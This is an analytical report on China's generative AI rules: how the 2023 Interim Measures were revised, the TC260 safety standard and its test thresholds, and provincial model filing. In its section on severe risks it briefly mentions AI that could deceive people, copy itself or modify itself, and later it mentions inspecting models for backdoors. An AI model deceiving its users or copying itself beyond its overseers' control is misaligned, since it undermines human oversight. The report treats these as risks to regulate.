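The public had until 10 May to comment. The *Notice of the Cyberspace Administration of China on Public Comments* (2023) directed people to a legal information website run by the Ministry of Justice, among other channels. According to the order issuing the measures (2023), a CAC leadership meeting approved them on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed. The six other agencies consented, and the order, dated 10 July, carries the names of all seven agency heads. The measures took effect on 15 August.

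The process took about a month less than it did for the algorithm rule, which had four signatories. The joint signing came 48 days after the CAC's approval, compared with 45 days for the algorithm rule. If the extra ministries bargained hard, they did not delay the text for long.

The order gives no date for the other agencies' consent. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a paper for a Japanese government research institute, Kawashima (2025) treats the CAC as having rewritten its draft by 23 May, which would mean it changed course in six weeks. But the CAC could also have changed the text in June, while the ministries were considering it, so it is harder to tell who softened the measures.

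### How the two texts differ

The draft's wording below comes from DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The final wording is translated from the Chinese text of the Interim Measures (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: "research, development, and use" of products, and services to the public | Art. 2: services to the public; exempts research and internal use |
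| Political content | Art. 4: output must "reflect the Socialist Core Values" | Art. 4: providers and users must "uphold" those values; longer list of political bans |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: "true and accurate" | Art. 4: "effective measures" to improve accuracy, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Art. 7: "ensure" veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7: "enhance" the same four qualities |
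| Source of base models | No requirement | Art. 7: must be lawful |
| Forbidden output | Art. 15: filter it and prevent a repeat "within three months" | Art. 14: remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Misuse by users | Art. 19: suspend or end the service | Art. 14: warn, restrict, suspend or end; keep records and report |
| Overuse | Art. 10: protect all users | Art. 10: protect minors |
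| Security assessment | Art. 6: all services to the public | Art. 17: services able to influence or mobilise the public |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Art. 20: up to termination of service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: up to suspension of service; no fine |
| Promotion of AI | Art. 3: one general article | Arts. 3, 5, 6 and 16: support for applications, chips, computing power and data |
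| Services from abroad | No specific article | Art. 20: technical measures against services that break the rules |

DigiChina's English version suggests that the draft covered all research on generative AI. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argue that this misreads the Chinese, which covered research only when the organisation also offered a service to the public. They were more concerned that the draft left "the public" undefined, so that a company licensing a chatbot for its own staff could not tell whether it had to comply. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, treat the final text as a real narrowing of scope, but if Sun and Zeng are right, it mostly clarified what the draft already covered.

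Either way, the exemption greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development, as Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) point out in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun. It also reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently.

No chatbot could reliably meet the draft's demand for "true and accurate" output, because language models sometimes produce false statements. Kawashima notes that a strict reading would have forbidden a company to release any model that made such errors. The final text allows some of them. For training data, the CAC kept the same four qualities but changed the verb from "ensure" to "enhance". A company that has collected text from millions of websites cannot guarantee that all of it is true, but it can show that it tried to improve the collection.

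The three-month deadline had applied to any output that broke the measures. The law professor Angela Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that removing the deadline spared companies a potentially immense expense, because training large models costs so much. The final text also limits the duty to illegal content, but it adds requirements to report that content to the authorities and to report users who break the law.

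This article sets out what providers must do when they find illegal content, but doesn't guarantee that they will escape punishment if they comply. Under another article, they are still responsible as producers of online content. Li Aijun (2023), in a commentary for *Global Times*, is therefore optimistic in comparing the first article to a "safe harbour", a legal rule that protects companies from liability if they follow set steps.

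PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) interprets the removal of fines and termination from the final text as a preference for correcting companies before punishing them. Regulators can still use the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. The CAC had already dropped an identical fine from its deepfake rule, so the 2023 deletion may have had little to do with chatbots.

The language on promoting AI grew from one article in the draft to two in the final text, Articles 5 and 6, with supporting phrases in Articles 3 and 16. The draft supported "indigenous innovation" and encouraged the use of "secure and reliable" software and data. The final text adds that the state gives equal weight to "development and security" and will supervise generative AI in an "inclusive and prudent" way. It also calls for shared computing power and wider access to public data. These clauses include no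 funding or targets, but officials who favour the industry can cite them.

### The six agencies that joined

The CAC issued the draft alone but issued the final text jointly with the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator (NRTA). Under Article 16, each agency must supervise generative AI within its own field. The article also names the press and publication authority, which did not sign the measures.

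Zhang describes MOST, MIIT and the NDRC as counterweights to the CAC's wish for strict regulation. MOST, which had stayed out of the two earlier rules, had an obvious interest in the exemption for research. Unlike the draft, the final text cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis, and MOST is the main ministry in charge of that law.

The final text encourages home-grown algorithms, chips and software platforms, which MIIT already wanted to promote, and the new Article 6 calls for shared computing power, an existing goal of the NDRC.

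The Ministry of Education's interest is less obvious. It supervises universities, which benefit from the research exemption and are encouraged in the final text to work with companies. Zhang cites a study of 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, which found that more than half had benefited from partnerships with leading universities and research institutes. The ministry may also have cared about the clause on minors, though the final version is narrower than the draft.

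The NRTA returned as a signatory, and a new paragraph in the final measures gives precedence to any separate state rules on using generative AI in news, publishing, film, television and the arts. That paragraph resembles the article on media companies in the final deepfake rule. The new reporting duties could help the Ministry of Public Security with its investigations, although the text does not single out the police to receive the reports.

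Ministries and clauses match more closely here than in either of the earlier rules, but the evidence is still circumstantial. The draft banned "unfair competition" and the final text also bans "monopoly", yet SAMR, the market regulator that enforces the antitrust law, did not sign the measures. The CAC can evidently add a clause in another agency's field without making that agency a signatory. This also weakens the earlier inference that SAMR obtained the algorithm rule's article on monopolies by signing that rule.

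### What scholars, firms and think tanks said

The debate on the draft was unusually open. China Daily's *Experts' take on AI service management* (2023) printed the views of three experts two days before the comment period ended. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu, criticised the requirement for accurate output at a conference at Renmin University in Beijing about two weeks after the draft appeared. According to Kawashima, Wu said that the requirement conflicted with how generative AI works, and that regulators should initially focus on illegal uses instead.

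Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, similarly objected at the same conference to a blanket demand for truthful training data and output. Sun and Zeng report that other industry representatives and lawyers doubted whether a company could verify data taken from the open internet or generated by another model. They add that developers of open-source models often don't disclose all their training data, so a small company building on such a model might be unable to assess it, retrain it or describe its data as the draft required.

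The draft required a security assessment for every service offered to the public. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting this requirement to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the final text does so.

The record doesn't show that any of these people caused the change they wanted. The scholars' proposal is closest to the final wording, but the CAC had narrowed the filing duty in the deepfake rule in the same way only months earlier, so it may have reused its own solution. Baidu's two requests also match the final text, which relaxes the accuracy requirement and focuses on illegal content and illegal use. However, CAICT was making much the same technical argument, and the CAC had worked closely with CAICT for years.

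Law firms and academics often credit the public comments as a whole for the changes. Duan, Cai and Jin attribute the exemption for research and internal use to the comments, and Zou and Zhang connect them to the narrower scope and lighter duties. The order of events supports this, but it doesn't show whose comments mattered or whether the CAC would have made the changes anyway. Han Kun, for example, mentions in its 2023 comparison of the two texts that it had published its own suggestions on the draft. But many people were pointing out the same impractical clauses, so a match between one commenter's suggestions and the final text is weak evidence of influence.

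Some scholars made a broader argument about national power. According to Zou and Zhang, the prominent law professor Wang Liming said China's greatest danger was falling behind in technology. The day after the measures appeared, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan called failure to develop AI the greatest source of insecurity. That statement came too late to affect the text, but it shows how supporters justified the result. No evidence links a particular comment to a clause in the measures as directly as advisers linked the reporting on delivery riders to the algorithm rule.

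### Bargaining, lobbying or a change at the top

Bargaining between ministries explains the pattern of changes fairly well. MOST and MIIT joined as signatories when the CAC weakened duties on research and model training, and the NDRC joined when the CAC added support for computing power and chips. Kawashima infers from this that other departments pushed back hard against a draft written by officials whose main job was to control public opinion. Zhang likewise sees a compromise after intense negotiations. Both rely largely on the texts and the list of signatories. Kawashima also suggests that the military may have sided with those who wanted faster innovation, because AI has military uses.

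The case fits Lieberthal's view that officials bargain mainly over tangible resources, since the final text softened the draft most where the measures affected industry. But the speed of the process is hard to reconcile with a theory in which several agencies can each block a decision. The CAC may also have relaxed the unworkable clauses alone and then invited the ministries to sign, as it had done with earlier rules.

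The effect of company lobbying is harder to isolate. Companies clearly objected to the accuracy requirement, and they had much to gain from the removal of the deadline and the fines. But the economic ministries wanted many of the same changes, so the text would have been almost the same whichever group had secured them. Companies also did not escape the most intrusive duties, which were to submit many public chatbots for assessment and to accept responsibility for what the models produced. At most, the evidence suggests that companies and their engineers supplied arguments that officials found persuasive.

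The timing gives more support to a change at the top. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the group of senior leaders that Xi chairs, called for attention to developing general AI, creating an environment that supports innovation, and preventing risks. It met 17 days after the CAC published the draft and 25 days before the CAC approved the measures. Kawashima thinks the leaders probably had the draft in mind, and notes that they mentioned development and innovation before risk.

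The official questions and answers on the measures (2023) list this statement as the first reason for issuing them and attribute it to Xi by name. Days earlier, Sheehan had written that state media were not describing Xi as directing the AI rules. The attribution shows that officials wanted readers to see the measures as following Xi's instructions. It doesn't prove that he ordered the changes, because officials have an incentive to credit him with any policy.

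A general turn towards growth is not enough to explain why the final text was milder. Kawashima dates the easing of pressure on technology platforms to spring 2022, a year before the CAC published its strict draft. The economy was also weak in the first half of 2023, with youth unemployment above 20% by June. The new factor between the draft and the final text was that the leadership spoke specifically about AI. However, the Baidu and CAICT criticisms came at about the same time as the Politburo meeting, and probably slightly before it, so the pressure for a milder text does not seem to have begun with the Politburo.

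The most plausible account is that the Politburo's statement strengthened people who already opposed the draft. This helps explain why the CAC conceded so quickly, but the statement was too general to explain the individual clauses, which fit the interests of the ministries and the technical objections of companies and CAICT. The leadership also remained concerned with security. On 24 July, 11 days after the measures became public, the Politburo called for the "safe development" of AI.

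### How lenient the final measures are

Zhang offers a more general reason for the softening. The Chinese government regulates AI companies, but it also makes plans for the industry, invests in it, supplies it with data and buys its products. Government funds have put billions of yuan into AI, and public agencies use facial recognition in security, transport and finance. She argues that a government with so many interests in an industry has little reason to regulate it strictly. American limits on chip exports and a weak economy gave China even less reason to do so. In her view, the harms from AI had also not yet become an immediate threat to social or political stability.

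Zhang therefore sees the measures partly as a signal. They mostly repeat duties from existing laws and leave hard questions open, such as when training on copyrighted material becomes an infringement. But they show investors that the government supports the industry, and they discourage regulators and courts from being too severe. She thinks the joint signatures make the signal more credible because they suggest that the agencies have reached a compromise. The word "interim" in the title weakens the signal, since the government can more easily change its mind.

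Her argument explains well why the economic ministries would resist a strict draft. It explains the change itself less well, because the state was already an investor and customer when the CAC wrote that draft in April, and also during the 2020 to 2022 crackdown on technology companies, which Zhang herself describes as severe. Her best evidence on the state as supplier and customer concerns facial recognition, where police and other agencies are major buyers. Public chatbots are a different business, and they create a political problem that cameras don't, because they can give millions of users content that the Party wants to suppress.

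That problem is the basis of the opposing view that the measures stayed strict where the Party cares most. The final text did not relax the political bans, and it added harm to national security and interests, the national image and social stability to the list. It dropped the draft's vague ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order" and refers to content already prohibited by law, which Kawashima considers more predictable for companies. But companies gained no freedom to let a chatbot criticise the political system.

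Several other provisions are also strict. Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of content, Article 17 keeps the assessment and filing duties for services that could influence the public, Article 19 requires companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, and Article 20 lets the authorities act against foreign services. Zhang's argument that the measures are lenient rests mainly on the research exemption in Article 2, the weaker duties on accuracy in Articles 4 and 7, and Article 14, which sets no deadline for retraining and gives companies more choice in dealing with users who break the rules. The removal of the fine from Article 21 also supports this argument.

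Official action around the time of the measures also supports the stricter view. In February 2023, before the draft appeared, the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Around the beginning of August, two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. The final text was easier for domestic developers than the draft, but ordinary users in China had fewer chatbots to choose from.

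Zhang accepts much of this. She describes a divided approach, with strict control of information alongside rules that favour industry, and differs from those who stress control mainly over which half deserves more attention. Comparing the draft with the final text supports her division, except that the final version keeps the duties on training data, even for data unrelated to politics. How strict those duties are depends on the technical standard that later specified them. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of that standard, includes a note expressing doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

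The final measures do little to address severe AI risks. They contain no test for dangerous capabilities, and they don't apply to a laboratory that trains a powerful model but doesn't serve the public. Zhang expects the government to act decisively once a danger becomes obvious, because a visible failure would damage its legitimacy, but she worries that the harm may be irreversible by then.

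## The technical standard that defines a safe chatbot

The 2023 measures set no pass mark for their security assessment, but TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, wrote one. It published a first draft in October 2023, a finished technical document called TC260-003 on 29 February 2024, and a draft national standard that May. SAMR, the market regulator, and the Standardization Administration issued the final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated all four texts, so readers can trace a clause from the first draft to the final standard.

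### Who sits on TC260 and who drafts

The CAC leads TC260. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists Wang Jingtao, a CAC deputy director, as the committee's chairman. But the secretariat is the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to MIIT, so the two agencies that matter most for AI companies both take part in the committee's work.

CESI is also the secretariat of TC28, the parallel committee for information technology, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026). SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists a chairman and three vice-chairmen from MIIT, alongside officials from the military's equipment department and the defence industry regulator. The chatbot standard went instead to the committee that the CAC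 chairs.

TC260 has been fairly open to companies for a decade. The CAC's leaders launched TC260's second committee in January 2016, and USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* reported that foreign companies could now take part. The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules* reported that membership rose from 48 to 81, and that most members were Chinese officials or people from domestic technology companies, though Microsoft and Cisco confirmed that they had also joined.

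A standard starts as a project proposal in one of TC260's working groups. Members then discuss a draft, and the committee publishes a version for comment. Under participation rules translated by SESEC (2019), a leading organisation is responsible for the drafting and others may join. TC260 published two drafts of the chatbot requirements for comment. None of the four texts records who commented or why the drafters accepted some suggestions and rejected others, so the only evidence of influence is the changes in wording and the list of drafters.

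Thirty-five organisations drafted the 2024 document, and 17 of them were companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, SenseTime and Zhipu AI. Forty-one organisations, including 23 companies, drafted the 2025 standard. DeepSeek, Kuaishou, Lenovo and Oppo joined, while SenseTime, Zhipu and Baichuan dropped out. Neither document lists a foreign company among its drafters.

CESI is listed first among the drafting organizations on both versions of the standard. Several agencies that signed the 2023 measures are represented through their institutes, including a Ministry of Public Security research institute and the NDRC's State Information Center. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who argued for AI development in 2023, is one of the individual drafters of both versions.

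TC260 set up a separate working group for AI security only in 2026, after the standard was in force. It called for members on 20 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026), and the group first met within two weeks. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) counts 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. The director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory chairs the group.

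### The 31 risks and the tests for them

The standard defines safe content as content free of 31 listed risks, in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, and "false and harmful information"
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets
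- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness, which count only for sensitive services such as medical advice, psychological counselling and industrial control

Before a company collects training text from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or harmful content, meaning any risk from the first four groups, the company may not use the source. It repeats the check after collection, then filters everything that remains.

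Companies use keywords, software classifiers and human reviewers to filter data and check answers. The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The category minimums add up to only 2,500 keywords, and the company chooses the rest.

A company also needs three banks of test questions. The main bank, of at least 2,000 questions, covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. The second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the third holds at least 500 that it should answer. The questions in the third bank have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs, among other subjects, so a company cannot pass by building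 a chatbot that declines to discuss China.

The numbers below come from CSET's translation of the 2025 standard.

| Test | Sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Filtered training data, human check | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
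| Filtered training data, automated check | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, human check | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, automated check | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

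Only two of these figures, the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate for answers, are in the main body of the 2025 standard. The others are in an appendix marked "for reference".

The 2023 measures require companies to "enhance" the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. For diversity, the standard requires several sources in each language. It covers truth and accuracy mainly in its rules for data that people label by hand. The tests for ordinary web text cover forbidden content, and a company does not have to measure how much of the text is true.

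### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot in Chinese. It samples a web forum and finds harmful content in 6% of the posts, so it leaves the forum out of its training data. In the remaining data, reviewers reject 120 of 4,000 items and software rejects 1.5% of a larger sample. The data passes, with 97% of the first sample and 98.5% of the second accepted.

The company then asks the model 1,000 questions from its main bank. Reviewers find a listed risk in 80 answers, so the pass rate is 92%. The automated check on another 1,000 gives a pass rate of 93%. The model also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. But it refuses 21 of the 300 it should answer, including harmless ones about Chinese history. That is 7%, above the 5% limit, and under the 2025 standard a model that fails on one result fails the whole test of model output.

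The engineers make the model less cautious. It now wrongly refuses only 12 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 4%, but it also answers 18 of the 300 it should refuse. That lowers its refusal rate on the second set to 94%, and it fails again because the standard allows at most 15 mistakes in each set.

On paper, though, a chatbot could fail every question on inciting subversion, the subject the Party cares about most, and still pass, because the tests set no minimum score for any single risk. A main bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on inciting subversion. A sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and getting them all wrong would lower the score by 2.5 percentage points. The refusal bank needs only 20 such questions out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300, and failing all of those would also be within the limit.

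A model can also pass by chance. One that correctly refuses 94% of the time would still have more than a one in four chance of reaching 95% on a random sample of 300 questions, and the standard doesn't limit how often a company may draw a new sample. The company also writes the questions. The published thresholds are probably not the whole test, since the authorities seem unlikely to approve a chatbot that called for the overthrow of the state just because its average was good enough.

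### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, and TC260-003 ranked even lower because it was a committee's technical document. Their practical force comes from the filing procedure.

Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires the security assessment but doesn't explain how to do it. The instructions are in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which SESEC described on publication as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. When they file, companies must assess themselves against each provision and submit the report. The company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign it.

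*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's filing system with Britain's register of government algorithms. It classifies the Chinese system as approval before market entry, counts the 2025 generative AI standards as part of the system's legal basis, and concludes that a company that fails to meet the requirements may be unable to launch. The paper draws on official documents and public register entries but not on rejected filings, which would best show which clauses officials insist on.

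The 2024 document did not bar a company from filing if it missed a requirement. The company could show that it had achieved the same effect by other means, or submit a plan for meeting the requirement later. Its report would then conclude that it "partially" met the requirements. The officials who received the report, usually in a provincial CAC office, decided on the filing.

The wording on filing became weaker as the text gained higher official status. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) stated that companies must assess themselves against every requirement before applying. The 2025 standard states only, in its introduction, that it supports filing, registration and testing. This may be because a recommended standard is the wrong place to create a legal duty. The change probably makes little difference to a company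 that needs approval.

### What changed between the versions

The first explanation to test is that standards bodies make the real rules. Every threshold in the table above is in the standard and none is in the 2023 measures, which fits this explanation well. The changes between versions fit it less well.

| Subject | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | April 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
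| Errors in answers | Not allowed | Take measures to reduce them | Same as 2024 |
| Another company's base model | Must have been filed | Must have been filed | No rule |
| Training on information blocked under Chinese law | Banned | Banned | No separate ban |
| Guiding the model towards "positive" content | Required | Required | No rule |
| Users who keep entering illegal content | No fixed limit | Act after three times in a row or five in a day | Company sets the limit |
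| Supply of chips and software | No rule | Assess whether supply is stable | No rule |
| Enough time for data labellers | Required | Required | No rule |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | No rule | No rule | Inspect regularly |
| Pass rates for answers and refusals | 90%, 95% and 5% | Same | Same |

The first row shows the limits of the committee's independence. In July 2023 the CAC dropped its demand for "true and accurate" output, to which Baidu and CAICT had objected. Three months later TC260's draft again banned erroneous content. The final version, which Baidu helped draft, returned to the softer duty in the July measures. Companies may well have complained again, but the drafters also had a simpler reason to soften their text, which was stricter than the binding rule it was meant to support.

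Most of the later deletions helped companies. The rule on base models would in practice have kept a small company from building on a foreign open model that nobody had filed in China. The ban on blocked information had, at least on paper, barred companies from training on much of the foreign internet. They can now use such text if it passes the same checks as other training data.

CSET's translation shows that the draft national standard of May 2024 had already dropped these two rules, along with the clause on positive content and the fixed limits for users. TC260 had published the previous version only 11 weeks earlier. Public comments on the May draft therefore cannot explain these changes. They came from inside the drafting process, where companies sat beside state institutes, or from early experience with filings. The comments could explain why the clauses on chip supply and on time for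 labellers, still in the May draft, later disappeared.

Dropping the clause on chips spared companies an awkward answer, because American export limits made it hard for any Chinese developer to promise a stable supply of advanced chips. But MIIT, whose institute runs the secretariat, wants developers to move to Chinese chips and might have been expected to keep the clause. The texts don't establish who asked for the deletion. The labellers, who had no organisation of their own among the drafters, lost their only protection against being rushed.

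Companies did not get easier tests. The pass rates and sample sizes stayed almost the same for 18 months, although the final version merged two automated checks of the answers into one. Companies may have helped choose the numbers before the first draft and been content with them, or they may have objected and lost. The first draft does not list its drafters, so it is hard to tell which happened.

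The drafters also made only one change to the eight political items. They removed ethnic discrimination from the entry on ethnic hatred, and it was already on the separate list of discrimination. TC260 was not free to choose the categories, because the CAC had fixed what a chatbot may not produce before the committee began its work. The 31 risks follow Article 4 of the 2023 measures almost item by item, down to the order of the kinds of discrimination.

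CSET describes the May 2024 draft as focused mainly on content the Communist Party objects to. This fairly describes the draft's emphasis, because the keyword minimums and the refusal test cover only the first two groups of risks. But those groups also include terrorism, pornography and discrimination by sex or age, which many governments would want a chatbot to avoid.

The CAC decides what content is forbidden and chairs the committee, but the evidence suggests that companies and technical institutes have real influence over how developers must prove compliance. Even some politically sensitive duties, such as steering a chatbot towards positive content, were negotiable when they concerned methods. Those methods make up most of the daily work for an engineer preparing a launch, but influence over them matters less than a say over the 31 risks would.

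### Severe risks without a test

The 2024 document was the only version to mention severe AI risks. In one sentence of its general provisions, companies were told to watch for long-term dangers and to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The sentence also mentioned models that help to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Neither the 31 risks nor the required question banks included these dangers, and the document set no threshold for them, so a company could comply by claiming to have paid attention.

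The drafters removed the sentence from the May 2024 draft and did not restore it. They gave no reason. The sentence may have fitted badly in a national standard of requirements that an assessor can check, and TC260 has since taken up these risks in separate, non-binding frameworks.

The 2025 standard requires companies to look for backdoors, monitor for malicious inputs and audit their code. These useful security measures protect the model from attackers but do little to establish what harm it could help someone cause. A company might include a question about making a nerve agent in its test bank, under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but it would still meet the standard if it left the question out.

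China is now promoting its approach abroad. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, SAMR announced that China was leading work on what it called the world's first international standard for the governance of generative AI. According to People's Daily Online's *世界初の生成AIガバナンス推進の国際標準* (2026), China also leads work on 29 international AI standards on common foundations and 49 on uses in industry, and the proposed governance standard deals with the technology's "systemic risks". The article doesn't define that term or describe any tests. If it includes loss of control or help with weapons, China is proposing an international standard for risks that its main chatbot standard doesn't test for.

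## Model filing in the provinces

A Chinese company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public usually has to go through two filing systems. The older one, algorithm filing, began with the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms. Large-model filing developed after the 2023 measures on generative AI, although the only filing those measures require, in Article 17, is under the existing algorithm procedure.

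*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, reconstructs the newer system from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other, and the procedures they described kept changing. One said that practice had started first and formal law might follow.

### Two tracks and a lighter procedure

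Companies file their algorithms online. The 2022 rule gives them ten working days after a service starts to submit their details, which suggests that its drafters wanted a record of services rather than a permit system. The CAC provides a separate self-assessment template for each of seven types of algorithm, including personalised recommendation, ranking and generative AI. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this filing was fairly easy and largely a formality.

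Large-model filing happens before launch, and officials test the model themselves. In practice, filing covers almost any chatbot or image generator the public can use.

Registration (*dengji*), a lighter alternative to filing, is enough when an app or feature directly uses a model that has already passed large-model filing. An example is a travel app that sends its users' questions to another company's chatbot and displays the answers. Local CAC offices handle registration, according to the CAC's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

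| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A video app's recommendation system | A company's own chatbot | An app that calls a filed chatbot |
| Timing in the rules or in practice | Within ten working days after launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Safety assessment report | Yes, from a template | Yes, with test questions and keyword lists | No |
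| Officials test the model | Not normally | Yes, often repeatedly | Test accounts required |
| Who decides | CAC, through its online system | Provincial office, then the central CAC | Local CAC office |

### From application to filing number

Guangzhou's industry bureau, which promotes local technology companies, publishes a guide to the process, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A Guangzhou company that has trained its own chatbot would go through six steps:

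1. The company reports to the Guangdong provincial CAC office and collects a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents. They cover how the model works, its training data and its content moderation, and include the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions.
3. It assesses the model, in practice against the TC260 standard, writes a safety report and sets up test accounts for officials.
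4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to fix, and the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
6. The central CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. If it approves, the company receives a filing number. If it does not, the company must start the filing again.

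The guide sets no time limit for either review. After the reviews, the CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company must display the model's name and number in its product.

The company has to provide two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters on and one with them off. Officials can then see both what an ordinary user would see and how the model answers without those filters. This would make it fairly easy to spot a chatbot whose answers are acceptable only because a filter catches the worst ones.

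Lawyers told Bit Wise that a company may have to retrain its model several times before officials are satisfied. Some believed that the CAC had contracted the testing out to other institutions. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies may keep repeating this process for a long time.

Scholars have disagreed about whether these requirements amount to licensing. Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view of large-model filing, while Zhang's description fits registration much better.

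Pi and colleagues note that large-model filing combines online submission with offline dealings with local CAC offices, including repeated consultations and testing, and that this process has no explicit legal basis. The written rule requires filing after launch, but officials insist on approval before it. Enforcement is therefore stricter than the rule, the reverse of the usual implementation gap.

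### What the registers contain

By November 2025 the Chinese register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities, according to a count by Pi and colleagues. About 76% of those entities had only one entry. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. Services that offer generative AI to users made up 67.3% of entries, and technical support for such services another 20%.

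These must be mostly algorithm filings, because only 748 services had completed large-model filing by the end of 2025. The two totals are easy to confuse, but the larger one is a poor measure of how many models officials have tested.

Public entries give only the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its main purpose and a number. The CAC releases them in batches as Word documents, with no way to search across them. DeepSeek had two entries, and the first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous. Outsiders could not have judged from that entry what DeepSeek was about to release.

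Large-model filings and registrations have grown quickly since then. The figures below come from CAC notices reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), two entries of Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The last row is from the November notice.

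| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC publishes only approvals, so a model's absence from the list doesn't mean that officials rejected it. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the news outlet 36kr that China had 305 large models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed filing. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

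### Differences between provinces

The clearest evidence on whether provinces favour their own companies is about filing speed. Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, gives a rough estimate of three to six months for China as a whole, but Beijing's average may leave out the time a file spends with the central CAC.

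Beijing's Mentougou district also advises companies on their filing documents at a registration centre it opened in July 2024, the first in the country, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation*. This help can shorten the process without lowering the standard, since a well-prepared file needs fewer corrections.

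Beijing's city officials treat the number of filings as an achievement. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government announced in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city had passed 200 filed models and ranked first in the country. By 28 October the total was 325, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

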